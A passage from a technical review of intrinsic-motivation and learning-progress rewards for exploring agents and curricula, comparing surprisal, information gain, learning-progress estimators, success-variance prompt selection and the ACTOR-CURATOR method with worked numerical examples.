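Elmoznino and colleagues call the excess on the right a Jensen gap, after Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Same-sample gain takes the logarithm after averaging over the rules that remain plausible, whereas information gain takes it before averaging. For a learner like the one with the coin, this gap equals the extra term that Bellemare and colleagues found ten years earlier.

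Both bounds converge to information gain, but the convergence of same-sample gain is of little use because information gain also shrinks as the agent collects data. After 100 tosses of the coin, same-sample gain exceeds information gain by only 0.0048 nats, but information gain is 0.0049 nats, so the excess has grown relative to it. This need not harm the policy, since doubling every reward does not change which experiment is best. The agent could choose wrongly only when the ratio of same-sample gain to information gain differs between two experiments that offer similar amounts of information.

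The summed future gain can approach information gain while there is still something to learn, if enough observations follow. For the first toss of the coin, whose information gain is 0.193 nats, the summed future gain averages 0.057 nats if one more toss follows, 0.155 if ten follow, and 0.188 if a hundred follow. The shortfall is the information the toss would have provided if it had come last. The reward for a toss with 100 before it and 100 after it is therefore only about half of its information gain, and the reward for the last toss of an episode is zero.

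### Tests with and without noise

All three of Elmoznino and colleagues' test environments consist of separate experiments. In the first, the agent has 26 measurements to learn an unknown smooth function over a square. The function is drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Each measurement falls in one of 64 tiles arranged like a checkerboard. Measurements are almost exact on half of the tiles, and on the other half the noise has a variance of 5, five times the variance of the function.

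With these settings, a first measurement on a noisy tile has an expected surprisal of about 2.3 nats, against 1.4 on a clean tile. But the noisy measurement provides only about 0.09 nats of information, while the clean one provides more than 2 if its noise variance is 0.01 or less. The agent rewarded for surprisal went to the noisy tiles, and the data it collected were less useful for predicting the function than data from random measurements. As its reward rose during training, its data became less useful for prediction. Agents rewarded for same-sample gain or summed future gain did as well as one rewarded directly for the quality of its final predictions. Same-sample gain overstates the information on a noisy tile by a factor of about 1.7, which is far too little to rank it above a clean tile.

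Elmoznino and colleagues could check their formulas because this environment allows exact Bayesian calculation. Over 10 training runs and 1,000 trajectories, the summed future gain exactly equaled the information gain minus the predicted shortfall, and the same-sample gain exactly equaled the information gain plus the Jensen gap, which confirms the algebra for a perfect predictor. The trained transformer's predictions were close to the exact ones, and policies trained with it performed about as well.

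The second environment is the code-breaking game Mastermind, with seven positions and six colors, which gives 279,936 possible codes. The agent makes eight guesses and learns after each one how many pegs are right. The third is a simplified version of Alchemy, in which hidden rules determine how six potions transform 108 kinds of stone, and the agent has five trials to discover them. Each has a noisy variant. In Mastermind, the game replaces one color with random colors wherever the agent guesses it, and in Alchemy, one kind of stone turns into a random stone.

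| Environment | Surprisal | Same-sample gain | Summed future gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, noisy | worse than random | matched the task reward | matched the task reward |
| Mastermind | near-optimal | comparable | comparable |
| Mastermind, noisy | worse than random | robust | robust |
| Alchemy | strong | somewhat behind | strong |
| Alchemy, noisy | worse than random | better than surprisal | best |

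The theory predicts the good results for surprisal without noise. If the response to a guess in Mastermind rules out nine tenths of the remaining codes, that response had a probability of one tenth and a surprisal of 2.3 nats. The information gain is also 2.3 nats, and so is the same-sample gain, because the same guess would certainly get the same response again. With an exact predictor, the three rewards are identical in any deterministic environment of this kind. The lower score of same-sample gain in Alchemy without noise must therefore come from errors in the trained transformer or from chance in training the policy.

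The results from the noisy variants of Mastermind and Alchemy are weaker evidence than those from the Gaussian process. Exact calculation was not feasible, so Elmoznino and colleagues scored the collected data with the same transformer that supplied the rewards. A policy could in principle score well by collecting data that suit this transformer's errors. The episodes are also far too short for the guarantee about long episodes to apply. The summed future gain did best in noisy Alchemy with only five trials, so it can be useful even when it falls well short of the true information gain.

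### When the sequence model is wrong

The theory assumes a perfectly Bayesian predictor, and a real predictor's errors affect the rewards differently. Surprisal includes the whole error, so the agent is drawn to whatever the model predicts badly. The other two rewards subtract one prediction from another, which cancels errors that both predictions share but not errors that differ between the two contexts. For example, a model may predict badly when an observation is hidden if it never saw a hidden observation in training. This did not affect the results, because when experiments are separate, the agent can leave out an action along with its outcome.

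Elmoznino and colleagues consider the mismatch between training and use a primary failure mode. The transformer learns from random actions, but a curious policy soon produces trajectories that random actions rarely would, and the transformer's predictions may be worst on those trajectories. The environment must also belong to the family that the transformer trained on. Training the transformer and the policy together could reduce the mismatch, but the rewards would change while the policy is learning from them. A large pretrained language model would cover more environments, though such models are often poorly calibrated as Bayesian predictors.

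The rewards are also hard to use in an agent that learns continuously over a single lifetime. The reward for each observation depends on everything that follows, so the agent can compute the summed future gain only when the episode is over. Without episodes, it would have to truncate the sum or sample from it. The context window also limits how much experience the model can take in, and in-context learning tends to level off as the context grows, so an agent might still need occasional weight updates to keep what it has learned.

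## Estimating progress in large neural agents

When a world model learns by changing its weights, the agent has to estimate progress from measured losses. One update to a large network barely changes the loss on a single transition, while the loss varies widely from one observation to the next. In the earlier example of a noisy source that the model could partly learn, the agent needed about 400 readings to detect the progress from one update. *Subjective functions* (2025) calls noisy sensory error the main challenge for rewards of this kind.

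Scoring both models on the agent's whole history would average out the noise, but Bhaskara and Wang point out that the total computation would then grow with the square of the number of steps. An agent could instead score both models on the data its designer cares about. However, Kim and colleagues note that such data are often too varied to score at every step, and that the agent may not know them before it has explored. Practical methods therefore use less computation by averaging over, for example, similar situations, past versions of the model or recent gradients.

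### Sorting experience into regions

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, pooled readings from similar situations. Their robot sorts its experience into regions, and each region has its own learner and its own list of past squared errors. With their typical settings, the reward for a visit to a region is

progress = average of the 26 errors ending 15 visits ago − average of the latest 26 errors

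The two windows share 11 errors, which cancel, so the formula compares the 15 oldest of the last 41 errors with the 15 newest. If the prediction errors on a source of pure noise follow a bell curve, this measure fluctuates by about 30% of the average squared error, compared with about 200% for the difference between two successive squared errors. A steady improvement also produces a value 15 times as large, because the windows lie 15 visits apart, so the ratio of progress to noise is about a hundred times higher. A longer window would reduce the noise further, but the robot would take longer to detect that it had started or stopped learning.

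The regions prevent the robot from comparing unlike activities. Without them, it would earn a reward for switching from something hard to predict to something easy, like Schmidhuber's agent walking from the white noise into the dark room. Separate learners also prevent one activity from overwriting what the robot learned in another. The robot begins with a single region and splits any region that has collected too many examples, 250 in one of the paper's calculations. It makes each split on one sensor or motor variable, at the value that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.

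Oudeyer and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that learned to predict its distance from a toy that reacted to sounds. One band of sound frequencies made the toy move at random, a second made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stand still, in which case the distance depended on how the robot drove. The robot concentrated first on the second band, which was easy to predict, and then on the third, and it rarely used the random one. Over 100 simulations, when tested on separate data for the third band, it reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times sooner than a robot that acted at random, and its final accuracy was higher.

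The early preference for the easy band may be partly an artifact. When a region splits, both halves inherit the parent's list of errors. The easy half then compares its own low errors with older ones from all three bands, which looks like progress even if its learner has not improved. The effect can last up to 41 visits, but it happens only once per split, so it cannot keep a robot in one place for long.

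The larger obstacle for neural agents is forming useful regions. The simulated robot had one sensor and three motor settings, and its learners looked up the most similar stored example. A color image of 160 by 120 pixels contains 57,600 numbers, and splitting on any one of them is unlikely to separate different kinds of activity.

In 2026, Blad and colleagues tested a related measure in experiments on image groups, where the designer supplies the regions. The reward was the absolute change in a group's average loss between two training passes, divided by the number of samples drawn from that group. It was about as robust to random labels as uniform sampling, but the choice of groups oscillated and the classifier learned more slowly.

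The formula may explain the oscillation. An average over fewer samples fluctuates more, and taking the absolute value turns every fluctuation into a positive reward. The formula then divides by the number of samples, which makes the reward larger still for a group with few samples. If a program cuts a group's share of the samples to a quarter of what it was, the reward due to chance rises about eightfold, and the program returns to that group.

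### A slowly averaged copy of the network

Achiam and Sastry's k-step progress needs no regions, since it scores two versions of one network on the same transition. But a short gap between the versions gives a weak signal, and a long one requires the agent to store many copies. Kim and colleagues replaced the stored copies with a single running average of the weights:

old weights ← γ × old weights + (1 − γ) × current weights

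reward = loss with the old weights − loss with the current weights

They set γ to 0.9995 in all experiments. With this value, the old model is about 2,000 updates behind the current one if the weights move steadily in one direction, yet the agent stores only two models.

Averaging also gives some protection against noise. When the earlier single-number model m is trained on pure noise with a standard deviation of 3 and a step size of 0.1, m keeps jumping around the mean. Its running average hardly moves, so it forecasts slightly better. Measured on new observations, the reward averages about −0.24 per visit, which gives the agent a reason to leave. Kim and colleagues' agent uses new observations for this measurement, because it computes the reward before training on them.

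One drawback of the long memory is that the agent can keep earning rewards for something it has already learned. If a model suddenly masters a source and its weights then stop changing, 37% of the gap between old and current weights remains after 2,000 updates, and shrinking it to 1% takes about 9,200. The controller also trains on stored rewards, some of which the agent computed with an earlier version of its model. Averaging a network's weights is not guaranteed to produce a sensible network, though this matters less when the weights change slowly.

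Kim and colleagues tested the reward in a simulated room divided into quarters. The agent stood in the middle and could only turn its head. In the mixed room, one object stayed still, one moved back and forth, one moved at random, and the last quarter held animate behavior such as chasing, imitating or playing peekaboo. In the noisy room, three of the quarters contained random motion. The researchers ran eight versions of the animate behavior in each room and measured the model's loss on test cases designed for that behavior, such as reaching for objects in new places.

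The comparison included two rewards designed to detect unfamiliar experience. In random network distillation (RND), the reward is the error of a network that learns to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. In disagreement, the reward is the spread between the predictions of several world models. Performance in the table is the final loss of an agent that turned its head at random, divided by the final loss of the agent being measured, so 2 means half the random agent's loss.

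| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Cases with no clear preference | Cases fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over a running average | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress over one update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Agents rewarded for one-update progress never got stuck on noise, but the two models being compared were often too similar to give a useful signal. Using a running average mostly fixed this problem. Agents with this reward turned to the animate behavior early and paid less attention to it as their predictions improved.

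The size of the advantage is uncertain because the standard errors of the two best results are 3.57 and 5.29, and the learning curves show only the best five of ten runs. The agents also had much of the perceptual work done for them. They received the exact positions of visible objects instead of pixels, and the world model was already divided into groups of objects that affect each other.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

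Learning Progress Monitoring, the method Hou and colleagues published in 2026, does without an old copy of the world model. A second, smaller network learns how large the old model's error tends to be in a given situation, and the reward is

reward = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

where the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual observation. Suppose the agent is using version 7 of its world model. One cycle then runs as follows:

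1. Over a fixed number of steps, version 7 predicts each next observation. The agent stores every transition in a memory and the log of every error in a short queue.
2. The agent trains the world model on the stored transitions, which produces version 8.
3. It trains the error network on the queue, so that this network learns to predict the log error of version 7.
4. Over the next steps, the agent's reward is the error network's prediction minus the log error that version 8 actually makes.

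The reward is zero until the queue is full. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the queue held 100 errors and the model updated at every step. The errors therefore came from up to 100 versions of the model, and the reward measured progress over a much longer period than one update.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement. If the error on a predictable transition halves in every cycle, the agent keeps receiving a reward of 0.69 per cycle, even when the error is already too small to matter. On a noisy source, a similar absolute reduction in squared error gives a much smaller reward. Reducing the error from 10 to 9, where the remaining 9 is noise, gives 0.11, while reducing it from 1 to 0.01 on a source without noise gives 4.6.

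A newly discovered place may even earn a penalty. Suppose the error is 0.01 in all the rooms an agent knows and 0.1 in a room it has just entered. If the error network predicts 0.01 for the new room too, the reward is ln(0.01) − ln(0.1), or −2.3. After its next update, the error network predicts 0.1 for that room. If the world model's error there has meanwhile fallen to 0.05, a second visit earns ln(0.1) − ln(0.05), or 0.69. As with k-step progress, the agent is rewarded for returning to the room and not for finding it, but here it can also be penalized for finding it.

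The reward is noisy because its two errors come from different observations. If an old and a new model were scored on the same observation, most of the randomness would cancel when one error is subtracted from the other. The error network predicts only an average error, so subtracting its prediction leaves all the randomness in the current error.

This matters more when an observation has fewer independent values. With Gaussian noise, the log error has a standard deviation of 1.28 for two values, but only about 0.006 for 57,600. The log error is therefore much steadier for a screen full of static than for a noisy pair of numbers. A screen that shows random photographs falls in between, because neighboring pixels vary together.

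Bhaskara and Wang also use a second network, which they call a critic, to subtract one error from another, but in the opposite order. Starting from the lifetime total of Schmidhuber's whole-history rewards, they derive a reward equal to the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain at the end of training. If both second networks simply learned the typical error in each situation, the two rewards would be exact opposites for the same error measure. But Hou and colleagues' network learns the error before the update, while the critic learns the error after it, so the critic-based reward tends to be positive in a surprising new place.

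In the grid that is half learnable and half random, the critic's agent ended with an average error of 1.86 on the learnable half, compared with 2.35 for random movement. One-step progress had done worse than random movement. When Bhaskara and Wang gave the agent the true noise level instead of the critic's estimate, the error was 1.74. On the random cells, the critic's estimate came within 5% of the true level after only 400 steps. On the learnable cells, where the true level is zero, the estimate followed the world model's error as it slowly fell. The reward there was thus closer to a smoothed version of one-step progress than to how much the model could still learn. This may be why the agent spent only 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95% when it had the true noise level.

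### What the theorem supports

Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem that relates their reward to information gain. It concerns a Bayesian learner that observes n values and updates its beliefs about the possible models. The reward in the theorem is the average log error of the models under the old beliefs, minus the log error of one well-fitting model. The proof implies an exact breakdown:

(n/2) × reward = information gain + KL(old beliefs ‖ new beliefs) + fit gap

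The fit gap is how much better the chosen model fits the data than the models do on average under the new beliefs. Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so the reward is at least 2/n times the information gain. If models with different squared errors also always give the data different probabilities, and these are not all the same, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

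More information does not always bring more reward, although Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. An upper bound does not imply a monotone relationship, and a small example shows that it can fail. Suppose an agent makes 20 measurements on each of two sources and considers two rules for each source.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the better rule beforehand | 50% | 90% |
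| Squared error of the other rule | 1.25 times as large | 8 times as large |
| Reward | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Information gain in nats | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Source B gives nearly twice the reward but less than a third of the information. The agent was already fairly sure of the better rule for B, so the data could not change its beliefs much, but the other rule fits so poorly that it raises the average log error. The theorem does support the weaker conclusion that a reward near zero means little information. Even this conclusion weakens as the number of values, n, grows, because the upper bound on the information is n/2 times the reward. With 1,000 values, a reward of 0.01 is compatible with up to 5 nats of information.

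Assuming bell-curve noise lets squared error alone determine how probable the data are under a model. The main text also assumes that the noise has the same width everywhere, which rules out the noisy TV, where some observations are far noisier than others. With a fixed width, the log probability is proportional to the squared error, not its logarithm. Hou and colleagues use the logarithm instead because it preserves the order of any two models, but the substitution does not preserve averages or KL divergences. A corollary avoids the substitution by fitting the noise width to each model's error. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is hard to extend beyond bell-curve noise and rely on experiments for other cases.

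The quantity in the theorem also differs from the one the algorithm computes. The theorem's quantity is an average over possible models, while the error network averages over stored errors in similar situations. The theorem also scores the chosen model on the data used to fit it, which creates the same bias as in same-sample gain. The algorithm avoids this bias by scoring the current model on a new transition.

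Hou and colleagues argue in a second theorem that the average over old models is necessary, because comparing with a single old model can give a negative reward even when the agent gained information. Their proof requires an old model that fits the data better than the chosen model, which is impossible if the chosen model is the best fit, as they recommend. A single old model could still fit almost as well and make the reward too small, so the average is still necessary for the bound.

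### Coverage and scores

Hou and colleagues first compared the rewards on the handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same image and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Their reward fell to about zero for both the 0 and the 1 after roughly 150 steps. A competing reward that estimates the noise level and subtracts it took about 400 steps.

In the simulated car task described in the first section, the learning-progress agent ranked fifth of seven methods without noise and first with it. Under noise it covered 67.0%, against 61.0% for an agent rewarded for disagreement in an ensemble of models. If the reported spreads of 14.6 and 5.0 points are standard deviations over the five runs, this lead is smaller than its standard error. The learning-progress agent also had the largest spread of any method under noise, which fits the point about noisy readings, since an observation in this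 task is only two numbers.

In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, the learning-progress agents visited about 1,348 on average across one version without noise and two with it, 7.6% more than the next-best method. Nearly all of the advantage came from the noisy versions. Without noise, they visited about 1,269 places, a figure inferred from the average. This was slightly fewer than the 1,276 for a method that rewards reaching places far in time from those already visited in the episode. The learning-progress agents visited more places when one wall showed static (1,434) than when there was no noise. Static should not help an agent explore, so differences of this size may be partly chance, although each figure averages ten runs.

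The method was tested on three Atari games, each with and without an idle action that displayed random photographs, and had the best score in four of the six settings. This noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, while its score in Ms. Pac-Man was 0.3% higher with noise. A competing method that led in Space Invaders without noise scored zero there with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began to score within 20 million steps, while RND took 40 to 50 million. The agent's intrinsic reward faded as the known rooms became familiar and rose sharply when it entered a new area, so any penalty for discovery was too brief or too small to stop the agent from exploring.

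These results measure how much of an environment an agent visited and how many points it earned, but not how accurately its world model predicts. An agent can visit many places without learning much about them. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, make a similar criticism of earlier work and judge 24 intrinsic rewards by how well the resulting world models support new tasks.

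The ranking of curiosity rewards changed between environments. Several did about equally well when agents controlled simulated bodies from joint readings. In Craftax, a gathering and crafting game that agents saw as images, plain prediction error did very well, while many rewards for reaching rarely visited states or for controlling outcomes were no better than random exploration. Good coverage in one maze is therefore weak evidence that an agent trained with the same reward will build a useful model elsewhere.

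### Progress measured inside the network

All of these methods estimate progress from the model's predictions, but a network can change a lot while its loss stays flat. The loss sometimes plateaus for a long time and then drops abruptly, and it can also rise for a while before falling further. A reward based on the fall in loss would be zero during the plateau and negative during the rise, even if the network was learning something useful.

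Blad and colleagues therefore look at the weights. Their reward, gradient-momentum coupling, appeared earlier as a defense against random labels. For each weight, it takes

|gradient on this sample × momentum| ÷ scale

and adds up the results. The momentum is large for weights that training keeps pushing in one direction. The scale is usually the recent average of the squared gradient, which keeps a few weights with large gradients from dominating the sum. If that average becomes very small, a value based on the size of the weight itself replaces it, so that the division doesn't inflate the reward.

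Averaging past gradients weakens noise without removing it. At the decay rate Blad and colleagues used, 0.999, random gradients leave a momentum about 2% as large as a typical gradient from one batch. A signed product would average to zero on such noise, but the absolute value leaves a small positive reward. They accept this because a sample that opposes the current direction of learning is also relevant to it. The program developed a slight preference for the groups with random labels once the classifier had learned the group without them.

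A second experiment tested which learnable material the reward favors. The images had fixed labels, most of them wrong, so the classifier could learn them only by memorizing. A program rewarded for prediction error started with the groups that had the highest loss, while one rewarded for gradient-momentum coupling started with those whose loss was falling fastest. In one variation, a group was easy at first but hard to master. The program visited it briefly, left, and returned for good about a third of the way through training, when the other groups offered little more to learn. A learning-progress reward should produce this order, but the classifier did not learn faster than with uniform sampling.

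Rewarding gradient-momentum coupling made a clearer difference for an agent that had to find its way through a chain of rooms to a goal. Blad and colleagues started with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a common design that encodes each observation as features that help identify which action the agent took, and rewards errors in predicting those features. They changed only the reward and ran each setting 50 times. With two rooms, an agent without any intrinsic reward did slightly better than one rewarded for prediction error. With six rooms, neither of these agents made much progress, while the agent rewarded for gradient-momentum coupling still solved the task.

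Prediction error failed because of what happened when the agent turned around. The agent saw only what was in front of it, and its model could not predict what a turn would reveal. The error stayed high, and in the largest environment the agent spent most of its steps turning. This noise was partly due to the model's limits, because the layout was not random within an episode and a model that remembered earlier views could have predicted some of what came into sight.

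The network also needs a gradient for every sample, but the extra computation slowed the agent only slightly, to about 2,500 steps per second compared with 2,600 for prediction error. Blad and colleagues did not test Learning Progress Monitoring in the rooms and say that it might help there too. They also concede that in the image experiments their reward produced the same order as one based on changes in loss, so the results do not yet show an advantage in the case that motivated the method, where a network learns while its loss stays constant. A persistent change in the weights also need not be useful. In the experiment with fixed wrong labels, the program earned its reward for helping a classifier memorize arbitrary answers.

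## Progress on the agent's own data and progress on a target distribution

A classifier that memorizes arbitrary labels makes real progress, but on data that nobody needs it to predict. Better estimates of progress cannot solve this problem, because a learning-progress reward measures progress on the experience the agent chooses, without reference to the target distribution. The agent's designer cares about the model's loss on that distribution, which might be a set of exam questions or the text that users will write.

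### A stepping stone, a distractor and a coin

Suppose a designer wants a model to solve sums written in an unfamiliar numeral system. Besides the sums, the agent can train the model on numeral drills, a bus timetable, or flips of a fair coin. The drills prepare the model for the sums, because it learns nothing from a sum it can't read. The timetable is as easy to learn as the numerals but irrelevant to arithmetic.

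Let a be the model's skill at reading numerals, d its knowledge of the timetable and b its skill at adding. All three start at 0 and can rise to 1. The losses in bits are

drills: 1 − a

timetable: 1 − d

coin: 1

sums: 1 − a × b

Each visit to the drills closes 10% of the remaining gap in a, and each visit to the timetable closes 10% of the remaining gap in d. A visit to the sums closes only a × 10% of the gap in b. The table gives the gain from one visit at the start, and again after ten visits to the drills and then ten to the sums.

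| Source | Gain on its own data, start | Target gain, start | Gain on its own data, later | Target gain, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral drills | 0.10 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Timetable | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These gains are exact, with no sampling noise or bias. The gain on the agent's own data correctly rules out the coin, but at the start it is the same for the drills and the timetable. If there were nine timetables instead of one, only a tenth of the early visits by an agent following this reward would be to the drills. Later, the agent would prefer an unread timetable to the drills because it would already have learned most of the numerals.

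Target gain ranks the sources correctly later on, but at the start it is zero for every source, including the sums, because a × b is zero while either skill is missing. The agent has no more reason to practice numerals than to toss the coin. It would have to visit both the drills and the sums by chance before the reward could guide it. Graves and colleagues listed this kind of flat start among their reservations about target gain.

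A real target loss is seldom completely flat, but a small slope may be of little use. If b started at 0.01, the first visit to the drills would lower the loss on the sums by 0.001 bits, a hundredth of the gain on the drills. If the loss on individual sums has a standard deviation of half a bit and the agent scores the old and new models on different sums, it would need about 500,000 sums per model to make the standard error of the difference as small as the gain. It would need far fewer if it scored both models on the same sums.

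In practice, designers usually give the learner a hand-picked list of tasks that all matter to them. They use the learning-progress reward only to decide which of these the learner should practice next.

### Competing measures of learnability

The first section defined learnability as the loss a learner could still remove within its budget. Nobody can compute that in advance, so researchers use substitutes, which they often also call learnability. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) uses the recent change in a task's success rate. *No Regrets* (Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) uses p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate. This is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome and peaks at p = 0.5. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann and colleagues, 2022) uses the current loss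 minus the loss of a second model trained on held-out data.

To compare them, suppose a model answers questions by sampling from its own probabilities, so its success rate is the probability it assigns to the right answer. The second model assigns 95% probability to the right answer on tasks it has learned.

| Task | Change in success rate | p(1 − p) | Loss minus second model's loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
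| Mastered, 100% right | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Half-learned, up from 40% to 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, guessing a random number from 1 to 1,024 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Impossible, calling a fair coin | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learnable but not begun, 1 in 1,024 right | 0 | 0.001 | 9.93 |
| Half-learned but missing from the held-out data | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1 |

In the last row, the second model has never seen such questions and guesses among four options.

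All three measures separate the half-learned task from the mastered one and from the hopeless guessing game. The weakness of p(1 − p) is that it stays at its maximum forever for the coin. The change in success rate is zero for the coin, but it is also zero for a learnable task that the learner has not begun.

Success variance is popular because of how language models learn from graded answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model samples several answers to a prompt, and the update raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt, which is why *Manifold Bandits* selects prompts by variance. With eight answers, the chance of getting both right and wrong ones is 99% at a success rate of 50%, 34% at 5% and 8% at 1%. Success variance therefore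 indicates whether a prompt will provide a learning signal for the next update, rather than whether the model will improve.

The success rate is also uncertain. *MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate, discounts old results as the model changes, and chooses prompts by averaging over that distribution. Luck also affects the training signal. In a group of eight sampled answers, the same correct answer gets a weight of 2.65 if it is the only correct one, but 0.38 if seven are correct. *MaPP* replaces this weight with its average over the groups the model might have sampled. With both changes, average accuracy was up to 2.45 points higher than with the strongest competing method for the same number of sampled answers. The changes make difficulty-based selection more precise, but a prompt graded by coin toss would still look ideal,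 even though the model could learn nothing from it.

Only Mindermann and colleagues' measure refers to a target, through the choice of held-out data. For a Bayesian learner it is exactly the target gain. Such a learner's total loss on two sets of data does not depend on which it sees first, so

loss on an example − loss on it after also learning the held-out data = fall in held-out loss from learning the example

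Computing the right side would require a trial update for every candidate example, while the left side requires only one extra model. Mindermann and colleagues simplify further by training that model once, on the held-out data alone.

Because the measure is a form of target gain, it also misses the stepping stone. A model trained only on the sums never learns to read numerals, so it does as badly on the drills as the untrained learner, and the drills score zero. Adding drills to the held-out data would fix this, but the designer would have to know already that they matter. The high score for the task the learner has not yet begun can also mislead, because the learner may lack the skills it needs to start.

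### The Minecraft curriculum

Kanitscheider and colleagues tested the change in success rate in Minecraft, a game of mining and building in which most items require other items first. The agent received a reward of 1 if it obtained a specified item, one of 107, within five minutes. Its inputs included a small image of its surroundings, its inventory and its health. Some items, such as dirt, were easy to get, while a diamond required a long chain of tools.

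They chose this setting because uniform sampling should do badly there. If N tasks form a chain and only the next one is learnable, only 1/N of uniformly sampled examples come from that task, so each batch must be N times as large to contain enough of them.

The success rate is a noisy measurement, and a curriculum needs its slope. Suppose the agent makes n attempts at each of two times separated by a gap. If the variance of the outcomes is σ² and the true success curve has curvature c, the squared error of the estimated slope is approximately

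2σ² ÷ (n × gap²) + c² × gap² ÷ 4

If the gap is short, the first term is large and the estimate is mostly noise, but a long gap makes the estimate include a period when the slope was different. The best gap is inversely proportional to the fourth root of n, so sixteen times as many attempts only halve it.

The curriculum used two running averages instead of two snapshots. The fast one followed the measured success rate over about 1,250 updates, and the slow one applied the same smoothing to the fast one. Learning progress was the difference between them. This method resembles Kim and colleagues' slowly averaged copy of a network, but it averages scores instead of weights.

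The smoothing makes the estimate lag behind the agent. Kanitscheider and colleagues compensated by transforming both averages before subtracting them:

f(p) = 0.9p ÷ (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

After this transformation, a rise from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as one from 60% to 70%. The curriculum therefore reacts strongly when the agent first begins to succeed at an item, which is when the lag does the most harm. The transformation also reflects the goal of learning many items a little instead of a few items perfectly. An item on which the agent makes no progress still scores zero, whatever its success rate. About 90% of the samples went to roughly the top fifth of the items.

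The agent also received an exploration bonus for obtaining any item on the list, whether or not it was the current goal. The bonus halved with each further copy of the same item within an episode. The dynamic form of the bonus covered only items that the agent obtained less than 10% of the time when asked.

| Training scheme | Items obtained in more than 5% of attempts |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 17 |
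| Uniform sampling, fixed bonus | 43 |
| Uniform sampling, dynamic bonus | about 70 |
| Learning-progress curriculum counting only gains, dynamic bonus | 79, with repeated collapses |
| Learning-progress curriculum counting gains and losses, dynamic bonus | 82 |

The collapses came from forgetting. When the agent got better at one surface item, the curriculum sent it to the surface more often, where it also improved at other surface items. Meanwhile, it forgot how to obtain items underground, and the curriculum did not respond because it counted only gains. The number of items the agent could obtain fell sharply and took 1,000 to 2,000 updates to recover. Taking the absolute value of the change fixed this, because the curriculum then also assigned more practice on items where performance was falling. The absolute value also turns chance fluctuations into apparent progress, as it did in Blad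 and colleagues' image experiment, but the long averages keep these fluctuations small.

Kanitscheider and colleagues call learning progress "a reliable measure of learnability", and their curriculum did follow the items whose success rates were changing. But the curriculum accounts for about 12 of the 65 items gained over plain uniform sampling, and the two forms of the bonus account for about 53. The team ran each scheme once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though they report little variation between runs. They also describe the study as partial work without comparisons to other methods.

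They did not test a curriculum based on intermediate success rates, but they give a good argument against one. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate can't rise above 20%, even when it has mastered the task. A rule that favors intermediate success would keep choosing this task because p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, would stay at 0.16, while learning progress would fall to zero.

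The study provides little evidence about target distributions, because the researchers wanted the agent to learn every item on the list and tested it on the same items it had practiced. The list also included intermediate items, such as the wooden and stone tools an agent needs to reach iron.

The list originally included, by mistake, six additional items that the agent could not possibly obtain. The final agent had a success rate of zero on 27 items, apparently including those six. Learning progress was zero for both the impossible items and the other 21, so it could not be used to tell which were worth further attempts.

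### Rewarding improvement under a fixed evaluation distribution

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, put the target into the objective. A language model, the actor, learns to solve reasoning problems, while a smaller model, the curator, learns which problems to give it. The aim is to raise the actor's average score under a fixed evaluation distribution over the problems. In each round, the curator selects 256 problems from 2,048 random candidates, the actor samples eight answers to each, and the algorithm updates the actor. The curator then receives, for each selected problem,

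reward = weight of the problem in the evaluation distribution × average of (new probability of an answer ÷ old probability × advantage)

The advantage is an answer's score minus the average score on that problem. With the ratio of probabilities, the old answers are enough to estimate the updated actor's score. A correction for how likely the curator was to select each problem keeps the problems it selects most often from getting too much weight.

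This reward measures improvement on the problem itself, regardless of which of the 256 problems caused it. Gu and colleagues show that the credit is exact if training on one problem leaves the others unchanged, as in a lookup table. In such a learner, no problem can be a stepping stone to another. In a neural network, a problem gets no reward for improvements it causes on other problems and may be rewarded for improvements that other problems caused.

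For small updates, the two errors can offset each other, because training on problem A helps problem B about as much as training on B helps A (both effects are proportional to the product of the two gradients). But they offset completely only if the batch resembles the evaluation distribution, and a curator is meant to choose a batch that doesn't. Numeral drills would also earn nothing if they had no weight in that distribution, and would initially earn the same reward as a timetable if they had the same weight.

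The same eight answers both train the actor and determine the reward, so this is a form of same-sample gain. Gu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but the proof treats the updated actor as if it did not depend on the sampled answers. Suppose an update mainly changes the probabilities of those answers, multiplying each by 1 + ε × its advantage. The average in the reward then works out as

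ε × p(1 − p)

Under that assumption, the reward measures the difficulty of the problem, and a problem graded by coin toss would receive the highest reward. How closely the real reward matches this depends on how well an update generalizes to answers the actor did not sample.

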